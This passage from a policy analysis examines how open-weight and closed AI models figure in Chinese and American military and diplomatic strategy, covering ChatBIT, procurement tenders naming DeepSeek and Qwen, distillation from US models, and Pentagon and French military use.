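The claim that free models give Beijing leverage over other governments is mostly conjecture so far. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the strategy to Huawei's telecoms business, arguing that China gives the weights away, sells the products around them and ends up with customers who depend on it. A commercial version of this is plausible. Alibaba gave Singapore technical help, and *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026) describes the city as a battleground for American and Chinese AI companies. But a company that gains a cloud customer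 does not necessarily gain leverage for its government, and there is no well-documented case of Beijing using an open model to extract a concession.

A comparison with development banks suggests why that would be difficult. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* likens the new Shanghai organisation to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up to finance projects in poorer countries. A bank can withhold the next payment on a loan, but China has already handed over the models. It can still withhold the next version, and any cloud services or chips that the country using them rents or buys from Chinese companies.

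The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe will only exchange one dependency for another if it adopts Chinese open models uncritically. The warning is fair for future models, but the two dependencies differ a good deal for a model already on European servers. The US government showed in June that it could cut off a closed model, while the Chinese government has no comparable power over downloaded weights.

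### ChatBIT and the early Llama model

The best-known military use of open weights is ChatBIT, which was built from an American model. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported on a Chinese paper from that June describing it. The paper's authors included researchers from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's leading research institute. They had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion weights to answer military questions, and intended ChatBIT for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions.

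The researchers described ChatBIT in a paper but didn't say whether anyone was using it. They had fine-tuned it on only about 100,000 military dialogues. They reported that it did better than some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but didn't explain how they had measured this.

Meta replied that its terms prohibited military use, so any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised. That was true, but the terms didn't stop the researchers, and Meta couldn't take the weights back. Meta also called the role of one outdated American model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. That argument was self-serving but reasonable. By the time of the paper, Chinese researchers could download a Qwen model that had beaten the Llama 2 model of about the same size in Alibaba's 2023 tests. If Meta had kept Llama closed, a team like this could have built much the same thing on Qwen.

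Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies could use Llama, as could their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Three days is too short to arrange such partnerships, so the report can't have been the main reason, though it may have affected the timing. Until then, Meta's ban on military use had restricted American contractors, who had reason to obey it, more than Chinese military researchers. In September 2025 Meta extended access to NATO, European Union institutions and several allies, including France, Germany and Japan. The licence for Muse Spark Open again prohibits military use.

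### What the Chinese military has asked to buy

Chinese military buyers soon showed more interest in Chinese models. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen tenders from military bodies that year naming DeepSeek, and only one naming Qwen. A tender is better evidence of demand than a research paper because it means an organisation intended to spend money, though it doesn't show that anybody delivered the system or that it worked.

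The two House committees found further procurement notices, described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

| Date | What the military wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for an office network, which staff could adapt locally | Z.ai's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command system | DeepSeek and Qwen |
| July 2026 | A model for a cyber range, where staff practise attacking and defending computers | DeepSeek |

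The committees named no real operation that relied on DeepSeek. They reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Z.ai's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They inferred from these visits, with "moderate confidence", that the unit was in regular contact with Z.ai, but didn't say what the meetings were about.

Much of the Chinese military's interest in AI concerns ordinary office and hospital work. The military has looked into using AI to write medical records and support doctors' decisions, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). It has also explored running DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on isolated networks for software development. Open weights suit these networks because users can copy a model onto machines with no internet connection. A closed model can run there too,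 but only if its developer agrees to install it.

Open release matters less to the Chinese military than these tenders might suggest. If DeepSeek had kept its weights closed, the military could probably still have bought a copy, and the government could have pressed the company to provide one. Open release lets the military avoid negotiating with the company and lets any unit experiment at low cost. It makes a bigger difference with American models, which the Chinese military could otherwise obtain only by stealing them.

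Closed American models have also helped Chinese military researchers. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Researchers at military and security-linked institutions had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems. This technique, called distillation, produces small models that the researchers can run locally. The papers and patents don't establish that any of the systems entered service, but they do show that keeping weights closed is only a partial barrier. A developer can close a suspicious account, which gives it some control that Meta never had over ChatBIT, but it can't take back the answers its models have already given.

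### What American and allied forces use

The evidence that American forces use closed models is much stronger. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service for its staff, with Google's closed Gemini as the first model. If Späth's account, drawn from press reports, is right, Claude has been used in war. Späth writes that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System ran on Claude and Palantir's software when it helped planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026, the month the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in their dispute over military uses. Späth adds that Maven's use peaked at roughly 20 billion tokens a day. OpenRouter handled more than a thousand times as many tokens on an average day that November.

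The American evidence on open models consists mostly of permissions, products and planned trials. Meta's 2024 announcement was a policy and did not show that any unit used Llama. Scale AI then offered Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned for national security work. In November 2025 *Wired* reported that EdgeRunner AI, a start-up, had fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss on military documents for use without an internet connection, and that the Army and Air Force were due to test it. Some units may use open models on secret networks, where outsiders wouldn't hear about it.

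American forces need open weights less than most others do because the companies with the best closed models are American and want their business. The dispute with Anthropic showed one reason they might still want open weights, since nobody can withdraw a downloaded model over how the armed forces use it. The Pentagon can also protect itself by not depending on any one supplier. A January 2026 memorandum, quoted by Singh (2026) in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, requires systems that allow "component replacement at commercial velocity", so that staff can replace parts as fast as companies release new ones. That could mean exchanging one closed model for another, as the Pentagon could do once OpenAI had signed its contract for classified systems.

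Allies without a leading laboratory have more to gain from open weights. They can't count on a closed American model staying available, as the June order showed, and most can't afford to train their own. France is partly an exception because it has Mistral. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on machines under French control. Mistral publishes some of its models and sells others, so this purchase agreement doesn't show how much the French forces rely on open weights. A smaller country could download the published models for free, but it would have to find the chips and engineers that France can partly supply at home.
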